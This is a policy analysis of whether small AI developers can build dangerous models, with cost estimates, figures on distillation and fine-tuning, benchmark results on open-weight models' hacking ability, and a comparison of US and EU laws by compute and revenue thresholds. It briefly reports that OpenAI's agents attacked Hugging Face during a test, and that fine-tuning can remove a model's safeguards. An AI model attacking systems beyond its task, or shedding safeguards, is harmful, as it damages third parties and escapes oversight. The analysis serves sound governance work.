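Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are both Chinese and both release open-weight models, but Alibaba is much richer. FLI's experts gave them almost identical scores, 0.88 and 0.87. China's rules may partly explain these scores. Companies there must assess the security of many AI services and register them with the government before launch, so they may put less effort into voluntary public documents. FLI gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to make the comparison fairer. It also noted that no binding national rule in China deals specifically with the most extreme risks.

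A company's age may matter too. The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all started in 2023, and the other six are older. A young company has had less time to build a safety team and write procedures, even if it has plenty of money. Three companies are too few to rule out coincidence, but xAI's youth would explain its failing grade much better than a shortage of funds would.

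Open release also affects the scores. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can filter requests and watch for misuse, while a developer that releases its model openly has to build protections into the model itself. Companies score higher on FLI's index if they prevent customers from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, but this is very hard to prevent with an open-weight model. Since small developers often choose open release to attract users, some of what looks like carelessness may come from that choice, though the danger to the public is just as real either way.

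Grades can also change faster than a company's size. The previous edition of the index, announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), graded eight companies. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, noted that Meta and xAI received some of the worst marks for how they were preparing for extreme risks. Seven months later, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth overall and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Meta had published more about its risk assessments, and reviewers noticed a change of attitude after new leaders took over. xAI didn't answer the new survey, and it received a failing grade for current harms after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. FLI had also added an indicator for serious incidents, so some of xAI's fall may come from the new method.

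Leaders' attitudes seem to matter a lot, but their public statements are an unreliable guide to them. Elon Musk has warned about AI for years and supported SB 1047, yet FLI's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company xAI. Anthropic's leaders did act on their concern while their company was small. It published its first safety framework in September 2023, before any other developer and when its revenue was still far below $500 million. It had raised a lot of money by then, so it is better evidence about well-funded startups than about a team of five. Anthropic now does far more testing than it did in 2023, but it dropped its pledge to pause after becoming one of the richest companies in the industry, so its history doesn't suggest that companies simply become more careful as they grow.

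## Whether a small developer can build a dangerous system

A careless developer endangers the public only if its system can do serious harm. A small developer can get such a system by training a model from scratch, training one on a stronger model's outputs, or altering an open-weight model that someone else paid to train. Training from scratch can cost more than $100 million, while altering an open-weight model may cost a few thousand dollars.

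### Training from scratch

Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, but a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in US state laws, is a convenient one to price. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so the run would take:

**10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours**

At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the computing costs about $139 million. To finish in three months, the developer would need roughly 32,000 chips at once.

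This covers only the final run. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, AI labs use most of the computing they pay for on experiments. If, for illustration, experiments and failed runs cost three times as much as the final run, the total computing bill would be about $560 million. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, so thirty of them would add more than $10 million a year.

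A team of five can't afford this, but a well-funded startup can. Safe Superintelligence has raised $7 billion, which would cover about twelve such projects.

The price of a given ability also falls as developers find better algorithms and prepare better data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing needed for a given ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. If that continues, an ability that costs $139 million today will cost $46 million in a year and $15 million in two.

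More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also from Epoch AI, in effect scores a model's capability as *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*, where *b* measures how well the developer uses its computing power. Among leading models that weren't distilled, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. With *k* at 0.168, that rise has the same effect as multiplying training compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Under other reasonable assumptions, the yearly gain ranged from none to fiftyfold.

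MIRI's study identified the model that had reached each level of ability with the least computing so far, and measured how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The minimum fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, depending on how the study averaged the levels. Its author expects a factor of about 20 over the next year, but would not be surprised by anything from 2 to 200.

| Efficiency gain a year | Basis | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
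|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, initial training only | $46 million | $15 million |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | $23 million | $3.9 million |
| 20× | MIRI, expectation for the next year | $7 million | $0.35 million |

The last figure in the table is the least reliable because it assumes that an unusually fast rate lasts two years. MIRI's rate also includes improvements that developers make after initial training, and some of those may come from copying stronger models. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates could change them by nearly a factor of ten.

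Very small training runs seem to gain much less from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with a gain of perhaps 20-fold for runs of 10^16 operations. But an H100 could finish a run that small in 25 seconds, so the finding is more relevant to a hobbyist than to a startup with $10 million.

Actual models show how far costs have already fallen. The table prices Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute, all at $2 an hour. The last column gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

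| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of final run at $2 an hour | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $29 million | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | $694 million | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | $92 million | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | $6 million | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | $8 million | 148 |

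Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 less than six months later, with about a tenth of the computing. Epoch calls its computing figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and thinks xAI used its computing inefficiently. But both Chinese models used less than 6% of the 10^26 operations that US state laws set as a threshold, so a developer can get close to the recent frontier while staying far below that threshold. The Chinese developers may have benefited from their competitors' models.

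### Learning from a stronger model

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their own models on Claude's answers, which is called distillation. According to an estimate in Epoch's newsletter, MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude. About 4 billion can be enough to distil R1, a DeepSeek model that reasons step by step before answering.

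The newsletter's author, Anson Ho, guesses that distillation cuts the computing needed for broad ability severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of the method. If distillation cut computing fivefold, the $139 million run would cost about $28 million.

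The reduction in computing can be much larger for a single skill. On a set of competition mathematics problems, distillation cut the computing needed by a factor of a hundred or more. This is worrying because someone who wants to attack computer networks doesn't need a model that is good at anything else.

Distilled models lose some abilities, and smaller ones lose more. The family of smaller Qwen models that developers distilled from R1 is an example.

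| Model | Active parameters | AIME (hard competition maths) | MATH (easier competition maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

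The smallest model still solved most of the easier maths problems, but on the science questions it did only a little better than guessing, which would score 25%. Ho adds that distilled models are sometimes tuned to do well on particular tests and do worse elsewhere, especially at recalling facts. He also expects that developers who want strong reasoning will still have to let their models learn by trial and error, which requires more computing and dedicated training tasks.

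A developer also can't copy answers that the stronger model won't give. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading US models with their safeguards off. It never gained full control of a target, while the US models did so in 20 of the 41 cases.

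The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of hacking. The results fit this explanation, but the accusation is unproven, and Moonshot might also have had too little computing power or put less effort into hacking skills.

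If this explanation is right, a lab that blocks dangerous requests also makes its model's most dangerous abilities harder to copy. This protection would end once an open-weight model had the same abilities, because a developer could distil from that model instead.

### Altering an open-weight model

Fine-tuning is much cheaper than either kind of training. As a rough rule, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. If a team of five fine-tuned a model of R1's size on 4 billion tokens, it would use 6 × 37 billion × 4 billion, or about 9 × 10^20, operations. This would take about 620 hours on one H100 and cost roughly $1,200. The original training run took about 4,500 times as much computing.

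The actual cost would be higher, since the team has to prepare data and will probably waste some runs. But even if it used its chips a tenth as efficiently, it would pay about $12,000. Fine-tuning may also remove safeguards built into the original model.

A few thousand dollars of training usually won't make a weak model expert at hacking, although it may bring out skills the model already has. If the model is already dangerous, a small developer may not need to train it at all. In hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a long simulated attack cost about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro. Some strong models don't need rented chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

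### How far open models lag behind

What a team of five can do depends largely on how soon open-weight models catch up with the best closed models, whose parameters are private. Epoch AI and AISI measure this lag by matching a new open model with an older closed one that performs about as well, then comparing their release dates.

| Published | Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
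| October 2025 | Epoch AI, general ability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch measures general ability with its Capabilities Index. The four-month lag in May 2026 was an average since January and corresponded to 8 points on that index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

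AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On one of AISI's longer tests in simulated networks, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI is less confident in this longer lag because it comes from fewer tests.

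AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking skills seems to have narrowed, though it may have stopped narrowing since then. Epoch's figure of October 2026 is for a newer model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, but Epoch used different tests, so the two results don't establish a trend.

Developers can train for well-known tests, so a short lag behind closed models on these tests may exaggerate how useful an open model is. However, some people who follow the industry think the recent progress is real. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow rapidly.

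The measured lag also doesn't predict when open models will match the newest closed ones. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the lag stayed at six or seven months, an open-weight model would match them in October or November. But a large jump may take longer to copy, and AISI says its results can't predict whether open models will make the same jump.

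Open models can already do some damage. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, on a simulated network with no active defenders. The two governments' institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. These results fall well short of showing that it could cause $1 billion in damage. But Z.ai and Moonshot are startups, and Z.ai is probably a small developer by revenue, so small developers can build systems with real hacking ability, at least if they have tens of millions of dollars.

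### Time to prepare

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give a reason to be less alarmed by falling costs. The same improvements that let a startup match last year's best model also let a large lab build a better one. They distinguish an access effect, where more developers can reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where each developer gets more performance for its money.

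A large lab will usually be the first to discover a dangerous ability. If an ability requires more computing than anyone can afford, improvements in efficiency will bring it within reach of a large lab first, then mid-sized companies and eventually individuals. By the time an individual has the ability, the lab has a much stronger model. Society therefore has some time to prepare before others get the ability. Governments could test the lab's model, and defenders could use it to find and fix weaknesses.

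A simple calculation gives the length of the interval for a developer that trains its own model. Let *R* be how many times more computing the leader used, *g* the yearly gain in efficiency, and *h* the yearly growth in the follower's own computing. The follower reaches the same ability after *T* years, where:

**T = ln R ÷ (ln g + ln h)**

The next table applies the formula to three illustrative followers. The first has a fixed computing budget, a tenth of the leader's. The second starts with the same budget but increases it fivefold a year, roughly the growth rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the largest training runs. The third has a fixed budget, a thousandth of the leader's.

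| Efficiency gain a year | A tenth of the computing, fixed | A tenth, growing fivefold a year | A thousandth, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 10 months | 6.3 years |
| 6× | 15 months | 8 months | 3.9 years |
| 20× | 9 months | 6 months | 2.3 years |

At the central estimate of efficiency, the growing developer's lag of 8 months is a little longer than most of the measured lags. Distillation and borrowed methods could account for the difference. The poorest developer would need years to catch up by training its own model, but, as Pilz and colleagues recognise, it can catch up sooner if a richer developer publishes its parameters. In practice, a team of five now has to wait only for open-weight models, which lag by well under a year.

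For some specialised models there may be no interval. Pilz and colleagues note that DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with only about 10^20 operations, which would cost $139 at the prices above. They think similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon. A small developer could be the first to build such a tool, although it would still need suitable data and expertise.

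The interval also helps only if somebody notices the danger. A large lab that tests poorly may learn what its model can do at the same time as everyone else.

### Whether defenders use the time

Software defenders can sometimes act quickly. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because hospitals can't adapt within a week as ransomware gangs can.

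An October 2026 study by Epoch supports Papadatos. The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Repairing a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the update, so a few months' warning may be enough for a software company that updates its product automatically, but not for a hospital with old equipment.

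Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than hacking. Pilz and colleagues note that a lab with a better model than an attacker's may still be unable to find a cure for what the attacker makes. They suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would help even if dangerous knowledge were widely available. Governments would need these controls working before the knowledge spread, and seven months is a short time to write and enforce new rules. The interval in biology also may not be seven months, since AISI's figures cover only hacking.

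### Why the leaders may stay ahead

People who worry mainly about large labs can reply that small developers won't have enough computing power to build the most dangerous systems. If the computing used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be about 3,000 times today's level in 2030. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Ho doubts that clever methods can make up for a tenfold gap.

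*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that progress at the frontier came mainly from more computing power. Efficiency gains mattered most for weaker models, where the computing power needed to reach a modest level of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period studied. Small developers should therefore find it easy to reproduce the abilities of older models but hard to produce new ones. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, likewise describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because closed models keep mastering new tasks.

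A large lab can also run far more copies of its model. A small developer with a similarly capable model might still be unable to run enough agents for an attack as large as the one on Hugging Face. But running costs are less of a barrier than training costs. At AISI's figure of $46 for a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2, a thousand attempts would cost $46,000, which many startups and some criminals could afford.

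These arguments make it likely that a large lab will have the most dangerous system at any given time, but a weaker system can still be dangerous. If a closed model can cause $1 billion in damage this year, an open-weight model that matches it next year can do the same unless defences have improved. Any team that could fine-tune such a model for a few thousand dollars would then have a dangerous system, including teams too small to test it.

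## Which developers current laws and bills reach

A team of five that fine-tunes a strong open-weight model may have a dangerous system, but as of December 2026 no American law on severe AI risks clearly covers the team. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on the most powerful models, but Congress has enacted nothing similar. The European Union has a broader law covering many kinds of AI. These laws apply to developers mainly on the basis of training compute, and under the American ones, revenue then determines which developers have the heavier duties.

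### SB 1047 and the veto

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) traces the first compute threshold in force to an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump later revoked it. In 2024 the EU included a compute threshold in its AI Act, and Wiener used one in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed that September.

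SB 1047 would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) adds that developers would have had to build in a way to shut a model down completely and would have faced new liability for critical harms. The bill would also have placed duties on cloud computing providers and, as CSIS notes, on auditors, whereas the later state laws apply only to developers.

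The bill also set out who was responsible for altered models. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became its developer only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible for the altered copy and would have had to take reasonable care over what others could do with it. A team of five working below the threshold would have had no duties under the bill. This would have made releasing an open-weight model legally riskier, which is one reason some open-weight developers opposed the bill.

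Newsom argued against regulating models by size. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models might give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so it would impose strict rules on a large model doing something trivial but none on a small one making critical decisions.

Later evidence supports part of this argument. AlphaFold, the protein model, needed about a millionth of the 10^26 operations threshold, and Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with less than 6% of it. But the argument is a reason to cover more developers, not to leave the largest ones uncovered in the meantime. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold and has no provision for specialised models.

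### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 sets two thresholds. Under the first, any developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". When it releases a new model, it must publish a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against certain employees who report a serious danger.

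The remaining duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Lawmakers raised this threshold from $100 million during drafting. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Its release reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state a summary every three months of the risks from using its models internally, and give staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns.

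The law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, also apply only to large frontier developers. A startup above the compute threshold must publish a report and disclose incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

The revenue test counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, so the test includes an owner's revenue but not a minority investor's. If Nvidia bought Reflection AI, and Reflection then trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, Reflection would immediately have the full duties, even with no revenue of its own.

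New York's RAISE Act now has almost the same thresholds as California's law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. According to the Center for Data Innovation, amendments in March 2026 removed the spending threshold and the distillation clause and adopted California's language.

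Removing the distillation clause probably exempted few small developers, because the original act applied only to companies that had spent $100 million in total. But without the clause, no state law now accounts for distillation, through which a cheap model can inherit the abilities of an expensive one. New York's law kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and CSIS finds no whistleblower protection in it.

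Illinois's SB 315 follows the same approach, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the three state laws as a single emerging framework. The main difference is that Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, while the other two states don't require one.

All three laws cover only foundation models, which are trained on broad data and suitable for many different tasks. They don't cover a tool that only designs proteins, no matter who builds it or how much computing it uses. Biden's order set a lower computing threshold for models trained on biological data, so it came closer to addressing Newsom's concern than the law Newsom signed.

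### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model's parameters. Developers of other general-purpose models mostly have to document their work and respect copyright, and those who release open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation.

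The compute line creates only a presumption, so a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model isn't dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, for example because of its test results or its number of users. This power could matter for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, which fall below the line by Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute.

Small and mid-sized firms get some relief under EU law but no exemption from its rules on systemic risk. The relief is mainly simpler paperwork, official advice and lower limits on some fines. The EU generally counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A startup with 100 staff, no sales and $3 billion in the bank could therefore qualify on turnover and get relief it doesn't need, unless larger companies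 owned too much of it.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 2 × 10^26 operations, a third of that would cost about $93 million at $2 per chip-hour, so a team that spends a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning would be far below the threshold.

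### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House as H.R. 9925. Obernolte said it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The bill has three tiers, and each adds duties to those of the tier below.

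The bill's lowest tier, frontier developers, covers any company that trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a report when they release a model and notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning about a critical safety incident. The bill defines an incident more broadly than California does: theft of a model's parameters counts even if nobody is hurt, whereas California counts it only if it causes death or injury. Companies in this tier can be fined up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

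A large frontier developer is a company that has earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The revenue threshold averages only about $17 million a year. These companies would have to publish a safety framework, register with the government, hire an outside auditor every year and report regularly on the risks from internal use.

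A company counts as a very large frontier developer if, over the same 36 months, it has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion on AI. Such a developer would need a government-licensed evaluator to judge continuously whether its precautions are adequate, with a report at least every six months. A compliance audit, by contrast, checks only whether a developer follows its own framework, which could be weak.

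A company has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A startup with no revenue could therefore spend $5 billion on AI and remain in the lowest tier. Requiring a company to pass only one test would close this gap, but it would also bring in any frontier developer with revenue of $17 million a year, however little it spent.

Developers in the lowest tier also don't have to test for danger. Their reports must include any catastrophic risk assessments made under their safety frameworks, but only the higher tiers need a framework. A startup without one could list its model's languages and intended uses, report no assessments and still comply. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend the startup's model in an emergency, because that power covers every frontier developer. But the licensed evaluators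 who must warn the government of an imminent catastrophe would work only with very large developers.

The bill is still far from becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. Trahan is revising it, and Obernolte hasn't signed on to her changes. Lau and colleagues say the changes would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan published a summary on 19 November, but not the new text. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by then.

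### Anthropic's draft and the other bills

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, known as the AEGIS Act, became public in October 2026 when Politico reported that the company had shown it to lawmakers. No member of Congress has introduced it. Covered developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators examine them, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government could block a model only through a federal judge.

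Published accounts don't make clear whether the draft keeps the financial test that would exempt most startups under Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft represents the framework's proposals, which suggests that it keeps the test. But critics quoted by thezvi found the draft weaker than the framework in other respects, so the two don't fully match.

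The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, has the narrowest coverage. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous system to be slowed or shut down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and the company offering it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill therefore does not cover a system that a company uses only internally.

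That gap affects large labs too. The bill appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it probably wouldn't have covered that attack. The attack involved an unreleased model and began inside a test, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to submit it to the Energy Department for testing before release. The department could demand the model's parameters, code and training data. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes no revenue test, so a startup above the threshold would have the same duty as the richest lab.

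Other proposals are less clear about which developers they would cover. In September 2026 senators were debating a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The American AI Security Act, a House bill of 10 November, would require the National Security Agency to review "covered" models before release. The Commerce Department would write the regulations for those models (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

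Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, promised an AI agenda that month, and Republican Senator Ted Cruz said he hoped for agreement on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But President Trump could veto a bill, and the scope and timing of any new law are uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

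### Four developers under the same rules

The effect of these lines is easiest to see by applying them to particular developers. The four below are illustrative:

- A large lab has trained several models above 10^26 operations. It earns $20 billion a year and has spent $30 billion on AI in three years.
- A well-funded startup has raised $3 billion and has no revenue. It has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. At the prices used earlier, and with experiments included, its computing cost about $1.1 billion, spread over two years.
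- A smaller startup has revenue of $20 million a year and has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 operations, for about $170 million including experiments.
- Five people have fine-tuned an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars. Another company trained the original with 2 × 10^26 operations.

The table shows what each would owe. For Anthropic's proposal it uses the June framework.

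| Law or bill | Dividing lines | Large lab | Well-funded startup | Startup at 3 × 10^25 | Five people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force); New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations; then $500 million yearly revenue | Full duties | Light duties | Nothing | Probably nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Close to California's | Full duties, with yearly audits from 2028 | No audit | Nothing | Probably nothing |
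| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 operations, or designation | Full duties | Full duties once it offers the model in the EU | Full duties once it offers the model in the EU | Nothing as a model developer |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | 10^26 operations; then $50 million revenue and $1 billion spending; then $5 billion and $10 billion, over 36 months | All three tiers | Lowest tier | Nothing | Unclear |
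| Anthropic's framework (proposed) | 10^25 operations, plus $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research a year | Full duties | Nothing, unless its research passes $1 billion in one year | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | $100 million training cost and $500 million revenue from the system | Covered | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered | Nothing | Unclear |

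Every law and bill in the table covers the large lab. They differ most in how they treat the well-funded startup, which has trained a model as large as a lab's. In California, until the startup releases the model, it doesn't have to publish a release report and has few duties beyond reporting incidents and treating whistleblowers properly. Nobody outside would learn what tests it had run. If it released the model there, it would have to publish a report, but still not a safety framework. In the EU, it would have to test the model and reduce the risks.

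The startup at 3 × 10^25 operations has no duties under any American law or bill in the table, because it falls below a compute or financial threshold in each. But if it sells its model in Europe, the AI Act imposes the same kinds of duty on it as on the large lab. American customers may benefit from the resulting tests, since the startup would probably sell them the same model. A startup that never offered its model in Europe could avoid these duties.

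### Whose computing counts

Whether the law covers the five people depends on whether it adds the original model's training compute to their own. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". California's law uses nearly the same words. This could mean that the altered model's total includes the original training, which would make it a frontier model because the original already passed 10^26 operations. It could also mean that the total includes only a single developer's work, to stop a company from splitting one large training run into several smaller ones.

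Another clause in California's law favours the five. A frontier developer there must have trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" the required amount of computing, and the five used less than a ten-thousandth of that amount. The FRONTIER Act omits these words, referring only to a company that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. A court could read that wording as either including or excluding the five.

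If the computing used to train the original model counts, the five would have to publish a release report and notify the government of incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million a day. A student who posted a slightly altered copy of the same model online would have the same obligations. If it doesn't count, nobody has to report on what the five have done. Even if it does, the bill might not cover their model, because it defines a foundation model as one "designed for generality of output", and a version trained narrowly for biology may no longer meet that definition.

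Under the bill, the duties of the company that trained the original model concern its own decision to release it. The bill counts releasing a model's parameters as a substantial modification when the release calls for a new risk assessment, and the company must then publish a report. Release is a sensible time for a check, but the report doesn't have to cover how outsiders might change the model by fine-tuning it, unless the company's framework or the government's minimum requirements call for testing that.

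For some of the strongest open-weight models, it doesn't matter whether the original training compute counts toward a fine-tuner's total. A team that fine-tuned Kimi K2.5, for example, would remain far below 10^26 operations even if all of the original compute counted. The compute thresholds would exempt both that team and Moonshot, the model's developer, from obligations for the model, however capable it is.

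### Which way the lines can move

If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. A fixed compute threshold would miss many models as capable as those it once covered. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called 10^26 operations an "acceptable starting point", but acknowledged that the threshold might miss some powerful models and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules.

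The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. The department must review them at least every two years and set them to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms and hardware. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to amend the law to lower the threshold and include its developer. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a broader or narrower definition, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it.

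The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold, and can designate a single dangerous model without first changing the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions in SB 53, but only the legislature can change them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, treats the choice of which companies to cover as an early decision that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

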